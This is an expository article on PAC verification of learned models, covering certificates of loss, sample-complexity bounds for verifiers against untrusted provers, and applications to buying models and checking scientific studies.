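The verifier and the prover each have their own source of data about an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$. They exchange messages, and at the end the verifier outputs either a hypothesis $h$ or "reject". For a number $\alpha \ge 1$, a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ is *$\alpha$-PAC verifiable* if there are a verifier $V$ and an honest prover $P$ that satisfy two conditions for every $\mathcal{D}$ and every $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$:

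- **Completeness.** When $V$ interacts with $P$,
$$\Pr\big[\,h \neq \text{reject and } L_\mathcal{D}(h) \le \alpha \cdot L_\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta .$$
- **Soundness.** When $V$ interacts with any prover, however powerful,
$$\Pr\big[\,h \neq \text{reject and } L_\mathcal{D}(h) > \alpha \cdot L_\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon\,\big] \;\le\; \delta .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the verifier applies the same standard as agnostic learning. If the best hypothesis misclassifies 12% of patients and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, an acceptable model misclassifies at most 13%. With $\alpha = 2$, it may misclassify up to 25%.

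The probability now covers the buyer's random examples as well as its coin flips, so even an honest seller can fail if the buyer draws an unrepresentative sample. The seller must not see the buyer's examples before it sends its messages, since it could then offer a model that had memorised them. For the same reason, a buyer who rejects one offer should draw fresh examples for the next.

A verifier could satisfy both conditions by ignoring the prover and learning a hypothesis from its own data, so a protocol is useful only if the verifier needs less data than a learner, or data that is easier to obtain. Goldwasser and colleagues also require double efficiency, which means that the verifier and the honest prover must each use a number of examples and computing steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $\log(1/\delta)$ and quantities such as the VC dimension.

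### A correct training run can produce a bad model

A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the promised training program can't reveal skewed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it may not help even if the data are good. A neural network can get stuck in a *local minimum*, where every small change to its parameters makes it worse although much better parameters exist elsewhere. The proof would then be valid even though the model was poor.

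A proof of computation is about an input that both parties know, but the buyer is asking about a whole population of patients, which she can learn about only by sampling. PAC verification doesn't depend on how the seller made the model, so a good model can pass even if the seller found it by luck.

### When the class contains a perfect hypothesis

In the realizable case, testing the model on fresh examples is enough. If the buyer's estimate is within $\varepsilon/10$ of the true loss, her threshold of $\frac{9}{10}\varepsilon$ ensures that she accepts every model with loss up to $\frac{8}{10}\varepsilon$ and rejects every model with loss above $\varepsilon$. The number of examples she needs doesn't depend on the VC dimension, because she estimates the loss of only one hypothesis, while a learner has to choose among all the hypotheses in the class.

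Hoeffding's bound is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and gives 60,000 examples for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and 90% confidence. This is pessimistic because the bound allows for errors that vary as much as fair coin tosses. When a model errs on only about 5% of examples, the number of errors varies much less, and the usual normal approximation gives about 3,100 examples. In general, the test needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

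The same test works even if the class contains no perfect hypothesis, as long as the best loss in the class is at most $\varepsilon/2$. An honest seller with enough data can then still find a model with loss below $\frac{8}{10}\varepsilon$.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

When no hypothesis is perfect, a measured loss of 15% can be close to the best possible or far from it. At one clinic, the blood value may be such a weak sign of the disease that every cutoff misclassifies at least 14% of patients. At another, a better cutoff may misclassify only 2%. Measuring the model's loss more precisely doesn't help the buyer determine which situation she is in.

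A rival seller can expose a bad model by naming a better hypothesis, and the buyer can test both on a modest number of examples. But the original seller has to convince her that no better hypothesis exists. To check this without the seller's help, she would have to estimate the loss of every hypothesis in the class at once, which takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, as many as agnostic learning takes.

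### A certificate of loss

For cutoff rules, the seller can prove that every rule makes many errors. Let blood values run from 0 to 100, and let $f_t$ predict "ill" for values of at least $t$ and "healthy" otherwise. Suppose that 6% of all patients are ill and have a value below 45, and another 6% are healthy and have a value of 47 or more. If $t \ge 45$, the rule wrongly predicts "healthy" for all the ill patients below 45. If $t < 45$, it wrongly predicts "ill" for all the healthy patients at 47 or above. So every cutoff rule is wrong for at least 6% of patients.

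In general, a *certificate of loss* for this class is a pair of values $a \le b$. It defines two regions with labels that conflict with an increasing rule:

$$A = [0,a) \times \{1\}, \qquad B = [b,100] \times \{0\} .$$

Region $A$ contains ill patients with low values, and region $B$ contains healthy patients with high values. A cutoff $t \ge a$ is wrong on all of $A$, and a cutoff $t < a$ is wrong on all of $B$, because then $t < b$ too. Therefore

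$$L_\mathcal{D}(f_t) \;\ge\; \min\{\mathcal{D}(A),\, \mathcal{D}(B)\} \quad \text{for every } t .$$

If both regions have weight $\ell$, no cutoff has a loss below $\ell$. The buyer only has to estimate two probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 22,000 patients are enough to estimate both to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

An honest seller can always find a certificate for half of the best loss. Suppose the best cutoff is 50 and it errs on 12% of patients: 8% are ill with values below 50, and 4% are healthy with values of 50 or more. The seller needs two regions of 6% each. It moves $a$ down from 50 until only 6% of patients are ill with values below $a$, say at $a = 45$. The ill patients between 45 and 50 then make up 2% of the total. There must be at least as many healthy patients in that range, since otherwise a cutoff of 45 would make fewer errors than 50. So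 the seller can move $b$ down from 50 until 6% of patients are healthy with values of $b$ or more, without going below 45. In this example, $b = 47$. The argument assumes that no single blood value has positive probability, and Goldwasser and colleagues give a version with rounding for data where some do.

Certificates of this form can't always prove more than half of the lowest achievable loss. If every patient's label is a fair coin toss, unrelated to the blood value, every cutoff errs on half of all patients. The best certificate puts both $a$ and $b$ at the median. Half the patients lie below the median and half of those are ill, so region $A$ has weight 25%, and so does region $B$. The certificate therefore proves a loss of at least 25%, while the actual loss is 50%.

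The complete protocol has a single message, in which the seller sends a model $\tilde h$, a certificate and its claimed weight $\tilde\ell$. The buyer estimates the model's loss and checks the certificate. If she accepts, then with high probability

$$L_\mathcal{D}(\tilde h) \le 2\tilde\ell + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde\ell \le L_\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{H}) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{4},$$

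and together these give $L_\mathcal{D}(\tilde h) \le 2L_\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$, so the class is 2-PAC verifiable. To sell a model with a loss of 15%, the seller needs a certificate of about 7.5%. At the clinic where some cutoff errs on only 2%, no valid certificate can show more than 2%, so the sale fails.

The factor of 2 weakens only the guarantee against dishonest sellers, because an honest seller sends a model whose loss is within $\varepsilon/6$ of the best. The factor matters little if the best loss is 1%, but if the best loss is 25% or more, the guarantee allows an error rate of 50%, which the buyer can match by predicting whichever label is more common.

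So far the buyer has saved no data. Cutoffs have VC dimension 1, so finding a good one takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, as does checking the certificate.

### Ten thousand cutoffs at once

Verification takes less data than training when there are many cutoffs to learn. Suppose 10,000 laboratories measure the blood value with differently calibrated instruments, so each needs its own cutoff. Goldwasser and colleagues call the class of such rules $\mathcal{T}_d$, where $d$ is the number of cutoffs. Formally, the inputs are numbers from 0 to $d$, and a rule has one cutoff in each interval from $i-1$ to $i$. The class has VC dimension $d$, so learning takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

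A certificate for $\mathcal{T}_d$ consists of one for each laboratory, with regions $A_i$ and $B_i$ that both have weight $\ell_i$. Since the cutoffs are independent, the total loss is at least $\ell = \sum_i \ell_i$. Checking the laboratories one by one would require patients from nearly all of them, so the buyer would again need about $d$ examples.

She also can't just check the totals. Suppose the laboratories are equally large and the seller claims that the labels at each one are coin tosses. It sets every $a_i$ and $b_i$ to the median, which gives a certificate of 25%. In fact, half the laboratories see only ill patients and the other half see only healthy ones. The regions $A_i$ still have a combined weight of 25%, and so do the regions $B_i$, as the seller claims. But a rule that predicts "ill" at the first group and "healthy" at the second makes no errors.

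The buyer can detect the seller's lie by counting pairs of patients who fall into the same region. If the claim is true, half of all patients are spread evenly over the 20,000 regions. In reality, only 10,000 of the regions contain anyone. If the buyer draws 2,000 patients, about 1,000 of them fall into some region, which makes about 500,000 pairs. The expected number of pairs that share a region is 25 under the seller's claim and 50 in reality. Random variation is about 5 under the claim and 7 in reality, so she can usually tell which is true. But her sample contains nobody from about 82% of the laboratories, and a learner with the same sample could only guess their cutoffs.

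Goldwasser and colleagues' verifier does this for certificates with arbitrary weights. The certificate describes a distribution over $2d+1$ regions, with weight $\ell_i$ on each $A_i$ and $B_i$ and the remaining $1 - 2\ell$ on everything else. The verifier notes which region each example falls into and runs an *identity test*, which decides whether an unknown distribution matches a full description or is far from it. For $n$ regions, such a test needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. The protocol as a whole takes about

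$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\log d}{\varepsilon^6}$$

examples for the verifier, up to a constant factor that depends on $\delta$.

The dependence on $\varepsilon$ makes this bound impractical. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it falls below $d/\varepsilon^2$ only when $d$ reaches tens of billions, assuming equal constants. Goldwasser and colleagues expected a better identity test to reduce $\varepsilon^6$ to $\varepsilon^2$.

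The honest prover also needs more examples than a learner. The identity test may reject a certificate with small errors, so the prover must estimate all the weights very precisely. The stated bound is about $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ examples, ignoring logarithms. It should probably be $d^3/\varepsilon^6$, because the test tolerates errors only on the order of $\varepsilon^3/\sqrt{d}$, and the proof uses $\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon^3$. For 10,000 laboratories, $d^3$ alone is $10^{12}$.

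Later protocols let the verifier use far fewer examples. Shafer describes one that needs about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ examples and has no factor of 2. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 32,000 examples, compared with a million for learning, ignoring constant factors. The prover sends a rounded description of the whole distribution, and once the verifier has tested it, she can compute the best loss from the description without more data. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reduces the number to $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ for rules that predict "ill" on a union of $k$ intervals. Its verifier only has to check that the description gives roughly the right loss for every rule in the class. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools for verifying other classes of Boolean functions.

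### Is the prover really necessary?

Goldwasser and colleagues use one construction to rule out two ways the factor of 2 might explain the saving in the original protocol. The first is that a learner who only had to get within twice the best loss would also need few examples. The second is that the buyer could estimate the best loss from random examples alone and use the seller only as a source of models.

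Suppose that half of all patients are healthy with high blood values, spread evenly over the $d$ laboratories. The other half are ill with low values and come from only some of the laboratories, each of which has at least a fraction $1/d$ of the ill patients. If a laboratory has no ill patients, a cutoff above all its values makes no errors. If it has some, every cutoff errs on at least its ill patients or its healthy ones. The healthy group is never the larger of the two, and its weight is $1/(2d)$. The best total loss is therefore

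$$L_\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{T}_d) = \frac{\text{number of laboratories with ill patients}}{2d} .$$

With 10,000 laboratories, the best loss is 12.5% if 2,500 of them have ill patients and 37.5% if 7,500 do. Estimating the best loss is then the same problem as estimating how many different values a distribution can produce. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved in 2010 that such an estimate takes at least on the order of $d/\log d$ examples.

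The same example shows that a learner still needs about $d/\log d$ examples if it only has to get within twice the best loss plus $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ at most 1/32. If the best loss is 12.5%, its hypothesis errs on at most 28.1% of patients. If the best loss is 37.5%, every hypothesis errs on at least 37.5%. Measuring the hypothesis's loss on a few more examples would therefore distinguish the two cases, and that takes about $d/\log d$ examples in total.

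| Task for $\mathcal{T}_d$ with fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | Random examples, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Learn to within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss | $d$ |
| Learn to within twice the best loss plus $\varepsilon$ | at least $d/\log d$ |
| Estimate the best loss without a prover | at least $d/\log d$ |
| Verify to within twice the best loss plus $\varepsilon$, with a prover | at most $\sqrt{d}\,\log d$ |

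The prover helps because checking a full description of a distribution takes less data than estimating one of its properties from scratch. But this advantage depends on the class. Goldwasser and colleagues designed $\mathcal{T}_d$ to have simple certificates, and also constructed a class for which verification saves almost no data if the output must belong to that class.

### Buying models

Goldwasser and colleagues propose two uses. The first is the purchase of models. The guarantee is only relative to a class of models, so the buyer must choose the class sensibly and still check that the loss is low enough for her purpose, since even the best model in a class can be useless. This use also requires a protocol for the class, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave protocols for commonly used kinds of models to future work.

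A long conversation with every buyer could be a lot of work for the seller. A certificate of loss avoids this because the seller can publish the same message for everyone. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) constructs published certificates for algorithms that learn by querying averages over the data, where each query depends on earlier answers. Running such an algorithm with $k$ queries takes on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ examples with the best known methods, while checking the published answers takes on the order of $\log k$. Each buyer uses her own data, and an accepted result is valid for her population even if the seller trained on a different one.

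### Checking scientific studies

The other proposed use is to check published findings with less data than a full replication. Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim to address most causes of failed replications, such as researchers' incentives, weak statistical training or incomplete reporting of methods. They also raise the objection that most studies claim a stated accuracy for one particular hypothesis, and anyone can check that claim with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ fresh examples and no prover.

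PAC verification is useful only when a study claims that no other explanation does better. Suppose a study finds that accordion players get a certain cancer more often. Accordion players may simply be older, so the researchers try to rule out age and other factors. They then claim that a rule based largely on accordion playing predicts the cancer better than rules that give more weight to age. If many factors can interact, the class of alternatives is large and verification could save a lot of data. The same applies to a regression study that claims to have found the best formula of a certain kind.

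The other examples come from genetics. A study may list the 100 genetic variants most strongly associated with a disease. Goldwasser and colleagues describe checking such a list as very similar to PAC verification, but not technically an instance of it. Another study may report that no variant on some chromosome is associated with the disease, and checking this negative result fits the definition exactly. The class contains one rule for each variant, which predicts the disease in everyone who carries it, and two constant rules, which predict "ill" or "healthy" for everyone. The claim to verify is that one of the constant rules is within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in the class.

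In this last case, verification can reduce the data needed only slightly. Labelling $d$ points in every possible way takes $2^d$ rules, so a class with 100,002 rules has a VC dimension of at most 16. Replacing $d$ with $\sqrt{d}$ reduces the data by at most a factor of four. The claim being checked can also be almost meaningless. If the disease affects 1% of people, predicting "healthy" for everyone is wrong for only 1%, so with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ this rule counts as near the best however the genes affect the disease. A meaningful check needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$ and therefore data from far more people. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that even a modest reduction in the cost of checking studies would be worthwhile. They expect the method to suit fields where researchers accept some false findings to miss fewer true ones.

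## How much data must the verifier have at the least?

The saving in the laboratory example doesn't extend to every class. Goldwasser and colleagues give a counterexample for *proper* verifiers, which may only output hypotheses from the class.

### A class that is as hard to verify as to learn

Suppose there are $n = 2d^2$ types of patient, and each hypothesis labels exactly half of them "ill" and the rest "healthy". The class $\mathcal{H}_d$ is a random selection of roughly $n^{3\sqrt{n}}$ such hypotheses. Its VC dimension can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of its size, so it is at most on the order of $d \log d$, and for a fixed $\varepsilon$ that many examples are enough to learn the class. A proper verifier needs at least on the order of $d$ examples.

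The proof uses only populations in which everyone is ill, so a hypothesis errs exactly on the patients whose types it labels healthy. In the first population, all $n$ types are equally common. Every hypothesis errs on half of the patients, so all are equally good, and the honest prover can get one accepted. In the second population, patients come only from the types that some hypothesis $f$ in the class labels ill. Since $f$ makes no errors on these patients, the verifier must not accept a hypothesis that errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them.

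A dishonest prover in the second population can behave exactly as the honest prover would in the first. The verifier cannot tell the two populations apart until some types appear twice in its sample, which is unlikely if the sample is much smaller than $\sqrt{n} \approx 1.4d$. With so few examples, it accepts some hypothesis $h$, just as it would in the first population.

But the same sample fits many choices of $f$. Because Goldwasser and colleagues chose the class at random, the sets of types that any two of these choices, $f_1$ and $f_2$, label ill have at most $\frac{3}{8}n$ types in common. If $h$ were acceptable for both, the two sets would share at least $(\frac{1}{2} - \varepsilon)n$ types, which is impossible for $\varepsilon < \frac{1}{8}$. So $h$ is bad for at least one of them. The argument holds even if the honest prover knows the whole distribution.

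The constants in the proof are weak. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 10\%$, the class's VC dimension can be as high as about 89,000, but the proof rules out only verifiers with fewer than about 140 examples.

The result also depends heavily on the verifier being proper. Everyone in these populations is ill, so the prover could send an improper verifier the rule "everyone is ill", which isn't in the class, and the verifier could confirm it with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. A similar method works whenever the input determines the label, if the prover can find the true rule and describe it briefly. Goldwasser and colleagues left the general improper case open.

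### A lower bound for every class

The opposite question is whether some class needs far fewer than $\sqrt{d}$ examples, perhaps only $\log d$. Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that none does. For every class of VC dimension $d$, a verifier that must work for all distributions needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

random examples. For $d = 10^6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about $10^7$ examples, compared with $10^{10}$ for learning, ignoring constants. Verification can therefore reduce the amount of data at most quadratically in $d$.

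The proof starts with $d$ equally common types of patient, which the class can label in every possible way. In one population, every label is a fair coin toss, so every hypothesis errs on 50% of patients. In the other, each type has a more likely label, chosen at random and kept secret, which patients of that type have with probability $\frac{1}{2} + 2\varepsilon$. Some hypothesis in the class predicts the more likely label for every type, so it errs on only a fraction $\frac{1}{2} - 2\varepsilon$ of patients.

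A verification protocol yields a test that distinguishes these populations. The tester runs the verifier on real examples and the honest prover on coin-toss examples, which it can generate itself. If the real labels are also coin tosses, the verifier accepts a hypothesis with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}$. If they lean, the simulated prover is in effect a dishonest one, so the verifier must reject or output a hypothesis with a loss of at most $\frac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$. The tester needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ further examples to tell the two cases apart.

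Liam Paninski proved in 2008 that any such test needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ examples. One patient of a given type provides no evidence of a lean, because the lean could go either way. Two patients of the same type have the same label with probability $\frac{1}{2} + 8\varepsilon^2$ if the labels lean and $\frac{1}{2}$ if they don't. Detecting a difference this small takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ pairs, and $m$ examples contain only about $m^2/(2d)$ pairs of the same type. Setting the two numbers of pairs equal gives an $m$ on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$.

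Mutreja and Shafer state the bound as $(0.3\sqrt{d} - 3)/\varepsilon^2$. They lose a factor of 16 in the derivation, so the first constant should be about 0.02, but the bound still grows as $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$. They never use the assumption that the verifier is proper, so the bound also holds for improper verifiers.

The bound doesn't apply if the verifier can rely on a strong assumption about the distribution. Realizability is one such assumption. Another is that a population of $n$ people has split into pairs, and each example reveals one random pair. Learning most of the pairs takes on the order of $n$ examples, but if a prover sends a complete list, the verifier can check it with about $1/\varepsilon$ examples, however large $n$ is.

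The lower bound also relies on labels that the inputs don't determine. If a fixed function determines every label, a verifier can sometimes use less data than the bound requires. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* shows this for functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute, with an honest prover that has unlimited computing power.

### A protocol for unions of intervals

The protocol with about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ examples, mentioned earlier for the laboratories, matches the lower bound's dependence on $d$. It also works for more general rules. Suppose a disease is associated with several separate ranges of a blood value, and a rule predicts "ill" for values in any of $d$ intervals. Mutreja and Shafer's protocol then works as follows:

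1. The prover divides the range of blood values into $12d/\varepsilon$ cells that each contain the same number of its own examples. It sends the boundaries and the proportions of ill and healthy patients in each cell.
2. The verifier runs an identity test to check these proportions against its own examples.
3. If the test accepts, the verifier computes the best rule from the description and outputs it.

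The prover doesn't need to send a model. Replacing every blood value in a cell by a single value has little effect on a rule's loss, because it can change predictions only in cells that contain an endpoint of one of the rule's $d$ intervals. There are at most $2d$ such cells. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at most 200 of the 12,000 cells, so the loss of any rule changes by at most about 1.7 percentage points.

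The number of categories in the identity test is proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, so the test needs about $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}/\varepsilon^2 = \sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ examples. The constants are large because there are two categories per cell and the test must be accurate to $\varepsilon/6$. If the remaining constants were the same as for learning, verification at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would need less data than learning only for $d$ above roughly 80,000. The honest prover needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

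### Verifying an algorithm instead of a class

Many training methods, including the usual ones for neural networks, come with no guarantee of finding a model close to the best in its class. A buyer may be satisfied with whatever a particular method usually achieves. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define verification for an algorithm $A$. The verifier must, with high probability, reject or output a hypothesis $h$ with

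$$L_\mathcal{D}(h) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_\mathcal{D}(h_A)\big] + \varepsilon ,$$

where $h_A$ is the output of $A$. The benchmark is the average over runs because the verifier doesn't have the data from any particular run and so can't know how well it went.

The definition also covers tasks without labels. Suppose a shop can stock 5,000 of 10,000 products and loses a sale whenever a customer asks for one of the others. Choosing a nearly optimal stock from sales records takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ records, where $n$ is the number of products in stock. With advice from an untrusted prover, $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ are enough. For $\varepsilon = 5\%$, that is 2 million records without the prover and 28,000 with it, ignoring constants and logarithms.

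Mutreja and Shafer give a general protocol for *statistical query algorithms*. These never see individual examples. They ask what fraction of the population has some property and receive an answer that is accurate to within $\tau$. A batch of such questions divides the population into cells. For example, asking about people over 60 and about smokers creates four. For each batch, the verifier asks the prover for the weight of every cell, checks the weights with an identity test, and works out the answers. If no batch creates more than $s$ cells, the verifier needs about

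$$\frac{\sqrt{s}}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, ignoring logarithms. It can use the same examples for every batch, because the prover learns nothing about them unless the verifier rejects.

Whether this saves data depends on the questions. If a batch includes a question about every possible combination of $s$ cells, answering it without a prover takes on the order of $s/\tau^2$ examples. But ten unrelated yes-or-no questions can create 1,024 cells, and all ten can be answered without a prover from about $3/\tau^2$ examples at 95% confidence. Verification would then take more examples than running the algorithm. The theorem's benchmark is also easy to meet, since it is the expected loss of $A$ when the errors in the answers, each up to $\tau$, do nearly as much harm as possible.

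### Testing only what the hypotheses can detect

The identity tests above check a description in total variation distance, which is stricter than necessary. A description can be wrong in ways that don't affect the loss of any hypothesis in the class. Bun and colleagues therefore measure the distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ using only a limited class $\mathcal{F}$ of yes-or-no functions, called *distinguishers*:

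$$\mathrm{dist}_\mathcal{F}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]\,\big| .$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every yes-or-no function, this *fooling distance* equals the total variation distance. Testing whether 40 yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed then takes on the order of $2^{20}$ (about a million) examples. For continuous data, no finite number is enough. If $\mathcal{F}$ has VC dimension $d$, about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples always suffice, and far fewer suffice for some classes.

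To verify a model, Bun and colleagues use one distinguisher for each hypothesis, which outputs 1 when the hypothesis misclassifies the example. Its average value is the loss of that hypothesis. The protocol has three steps:

1. The prover sends a full description $\mathcal{D}'$ of the distribution, along with a hypothesis $h$.
2. Without using any data, the verifier computes whether $h$ has the lowest loss in the class under $\mathcal{D}'$, and rejects if it doesn't.
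3. The verifier tests $\mathcal{D}'$ against its examples. It must reject with high probability if any hypothesis has a loss under $\mathcal{D}'$ that differs from its true loss by more than $\varepsilon/2$. If the test accepts, it outputs $h$.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 2\%$ and $h$ has a loss of 12% under the description. If the verifier accepts, then with high probability the true loss of $h$ is at most 13%, and no hypothesis in the class has a true loss below 11%.

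Bun and colleagues also show how to build the test in step 3 from one that ignores labels and uses the hypotheses as distinguishers. Existing identity tests can therefore be turned into verification protocols, with about twice as many examples plus a term of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. They use this to reach $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ for unions of $k$ intervals, which matches Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound in $k$ and $\varepsilon$.

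The second application covers rules that combine several measurements and predict "ill" inside any of $k$ disjoint rectangles. No protocol for this class was known before. In a fixed number of dimensions, the verifier needs about $k^{6/7}$ examples, times a power of $\log k$ and a very large power of $1/\varepsilon$. The saving is only theoretical so far, because in two dimensions $k^{6/7}\log^2 k$ falls below $k$ only when $k$ exceeds about $10^{24}$, even if one ignores $\varepsilon$ and uses the smaller of the two logarithmic powers that Bun and colleagues state.

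These results concern only the number of examples the verifier needs. The honest prover knows the distribution exactly, its message may be arbitrarily long, and the verifier may have to search through every hypothesis in the class. Bun and colleagues expect that doubly efficient versions exist for their two applications, but don't construct them.

The connection also works partly in the other direction. Simulating a prover on coin-toss labels, as Mutreja and Shafer do, turns a verification protocol into an identity test for a distribution with such labels. This gives a lower bound based on *Rademacher complexity* $\mathcal{R}_m$, which measures how well, on average, the best function in the class matches coin-toss labels on $m$ random inputs. It ranges from 0 for no correlation to 1 for a perfect match. If $\mathcal{R}_m > 4\varepsilon$ and $m$ is at least a constant times $1/\varepsilon^4$,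 the verifier needs on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ examples. The bound applies to protocols that are sound for every distribution, even if the honest prover has to succeed only when the inputs follow one known distribution.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose we divide $m$ random inputs into two groups by coin tosses. If the class can match coin-toss labels well, some function in it distinguishes at least one of the groups from the original distribution. But someone who draws far fewer than $\sqrt{m}$ examples from that group will probably see no repeats, so the examples will look like draws from the original distribution.

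### What makes a class cheap to verify?

The number of examples a verifier needs lies between the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ and $d/\varepsilon^2$, with the upper limit holding because the verifier can always ignore the prover and learn by itself. The VC dimension $d$ doesn't determine where in this range a class falls, at least for proper verifiers, because unions of intervals are at the lower end and the random class $\mathcal{H}_d$ is close to the upper end. Mutreja and Shafer think it likely that some classes need close to $d$ examples even with an improper verifier, and they leave open which property of a class determines the number needed. Rademacher complexity gives upper and lower bounds for identity testing that differ by a square, and Bun and colleagues show that each is nearly tight for some class, so it doesn't determine the number either.

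The class of unions of intervals takes little data to verify because each rule changes its prediction at only a few places, so a description with about $d/\varepsilon$ cells gives nearly the right loss for every rule. Mutreja and Shafer suggest that a similar method may work for other classes whose predictions rarely change between nearby inputs.

The hypotheses in $\mathcal{H}_d$ have no such structure, and the shop's problem helps to show why verifying them therefore takes so many examples. If the shop chooses half of $2d^2$ products and may choose any half, the class has VC dimension $d^2$, and verification takes on the order of $\sqrt{d^2} = d$ examples, far fewer than learning needs. $\mathcal{H}_d$ keeps only a small random selection of these halves. This reduces the VC dimension to at most about $d \log d$, and so reduces the number of examples needed for learning. But the verifier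 still needs on the order of $d$ examples before any product appears twice, so verification takes as many examples as before.

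## Can random examples suffice when the learner had to choose its own?

In the protocols so far, the seller has had more data than the buyer, but of the same kind. A seller may also have a better kind. For example, a drug company can test any compound it likes, while a hospital sees only the patients who come in. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a verifier with only random examples can check a model whose training required queries, which are labels for inputs the learner chose. They found that it can for a large class of functions.

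### Parities with some wrong labels

A *parity* outputs whether a bit string has an odd number of ones in certain positions. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits, nobody knows which positions count, and the labels are wrong on 10% of inputs.

The problem is easy with queries. To find out whether position 5 counts, the learner picks a random input, queries its label, flips the fifth bit and queries again. If the position counts, the correct labels differ. Both labels are right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over a few dozen random inputs shows whether the position counts. Self-correction for linear functions uses the same idea.

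With random examples, two inputs that differ in a single bit almost never appear. If all the labels were right, each example would give a linear equation, and slightly more than 1,000 equations would determine the positions. But a single wrong equation spoils the solution, and the probability that 1,000 labels are all right is only about $10^{-46}$. The *learning parity with noise* assumption, on which some cryptography relies, is that no efficient algorithm can recover the positions from noisy random examples. A few thousand examples are enough to determine the answer, but finding it takes too much computing time, because there are $2^{1000}$ candidate parities to test and the known faster methods are still far too slow.

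### Fourier coefficients

Write the labels as 1 and −1. For a set $S$ of positions, let $\chi_S(x)$ be 1 if $x$ has an even number of ones in $S$, and −1 if it has an odd number. Here is the parity of positions 1 and 3 on three bits, with a function $f$ that differs from it only at 111:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\chi_{\{1,3\}}$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
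| $f$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The *Fourier coefficient* of $f$ at $S$ is

$$\hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)\big],$$

where $x$ is uniformly random. It equals the fraction of inputs on which $f$ and the parity agree, minus the fraction on which they differ. For $S = \{1,3\}$ this is $\frac78 - \frac18 = \frac34$. For the other seven sets, including the empty one, it is $\frac14$ or $-\frac14$. A parity with coefficient $c$ errs on a fraction $(1-c)/2$ of inputs, so the best parity is the one with the largest coefficient.

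The squares of the eight coefficients add up to $\frac{9}{16} + \frac{7}{16} = 1$. The sum is 1 for every function with values 1 and −1 (Parseval's identity), so at most $1/\tau^2$ coefficients can have size $\tau$ or more. The coefficients also determine the function, because $f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\chi_S(x)$. A function is *$t$-sparse* if at most $t$ of its coefficients are nonzero. For example, a decision tree that tests at most three yes-or-no features on each input has at most 64 nonzero coefficients, however many features there are.

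A coefficient is an average, so the verifier can estimate any single coefficient from random examples. About 740 examples are enough for an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence. But a function on 100 bits has $2^{100}$ coefficients, too many to estimate one by one, so the prover could send a list of the large ones. Small coefficients on the list would do no harm, since the verifier would estimate them and find that they are small. A dishonest prover could still leave out a large one.

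### The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, published in 1989, uses queries to find every coefficient of size at least $\tau$. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, the verifier runs this algorithm and passes its queries to the prover. It arranges them so that some fall on its own random examples, whose labels it already knows. One round works as follows:

1. The verifier takes $m$ random examples, picks a secret position $i^*$ and flips that bit in each input. Adding the flipped inputs together modulo 2, in every combination, gives a set $H$ of $2^m$ points. The verifier sends the prover a random set of $m$ points that generates $H$.
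2. For every point in $H$ and each of the $n$ positions, the prover flips the bit in that position and returns the label of the result.
3. Flipping bit $i^*$ a second time restores the verifier's original inputs, so their labels are among the answers. The verifier rejects if any of them is wrong.
4. Otherwise, the verifier searches the answers for large coefficients.

For $n = 100$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the protocol uses $m = 26$ examples per round.

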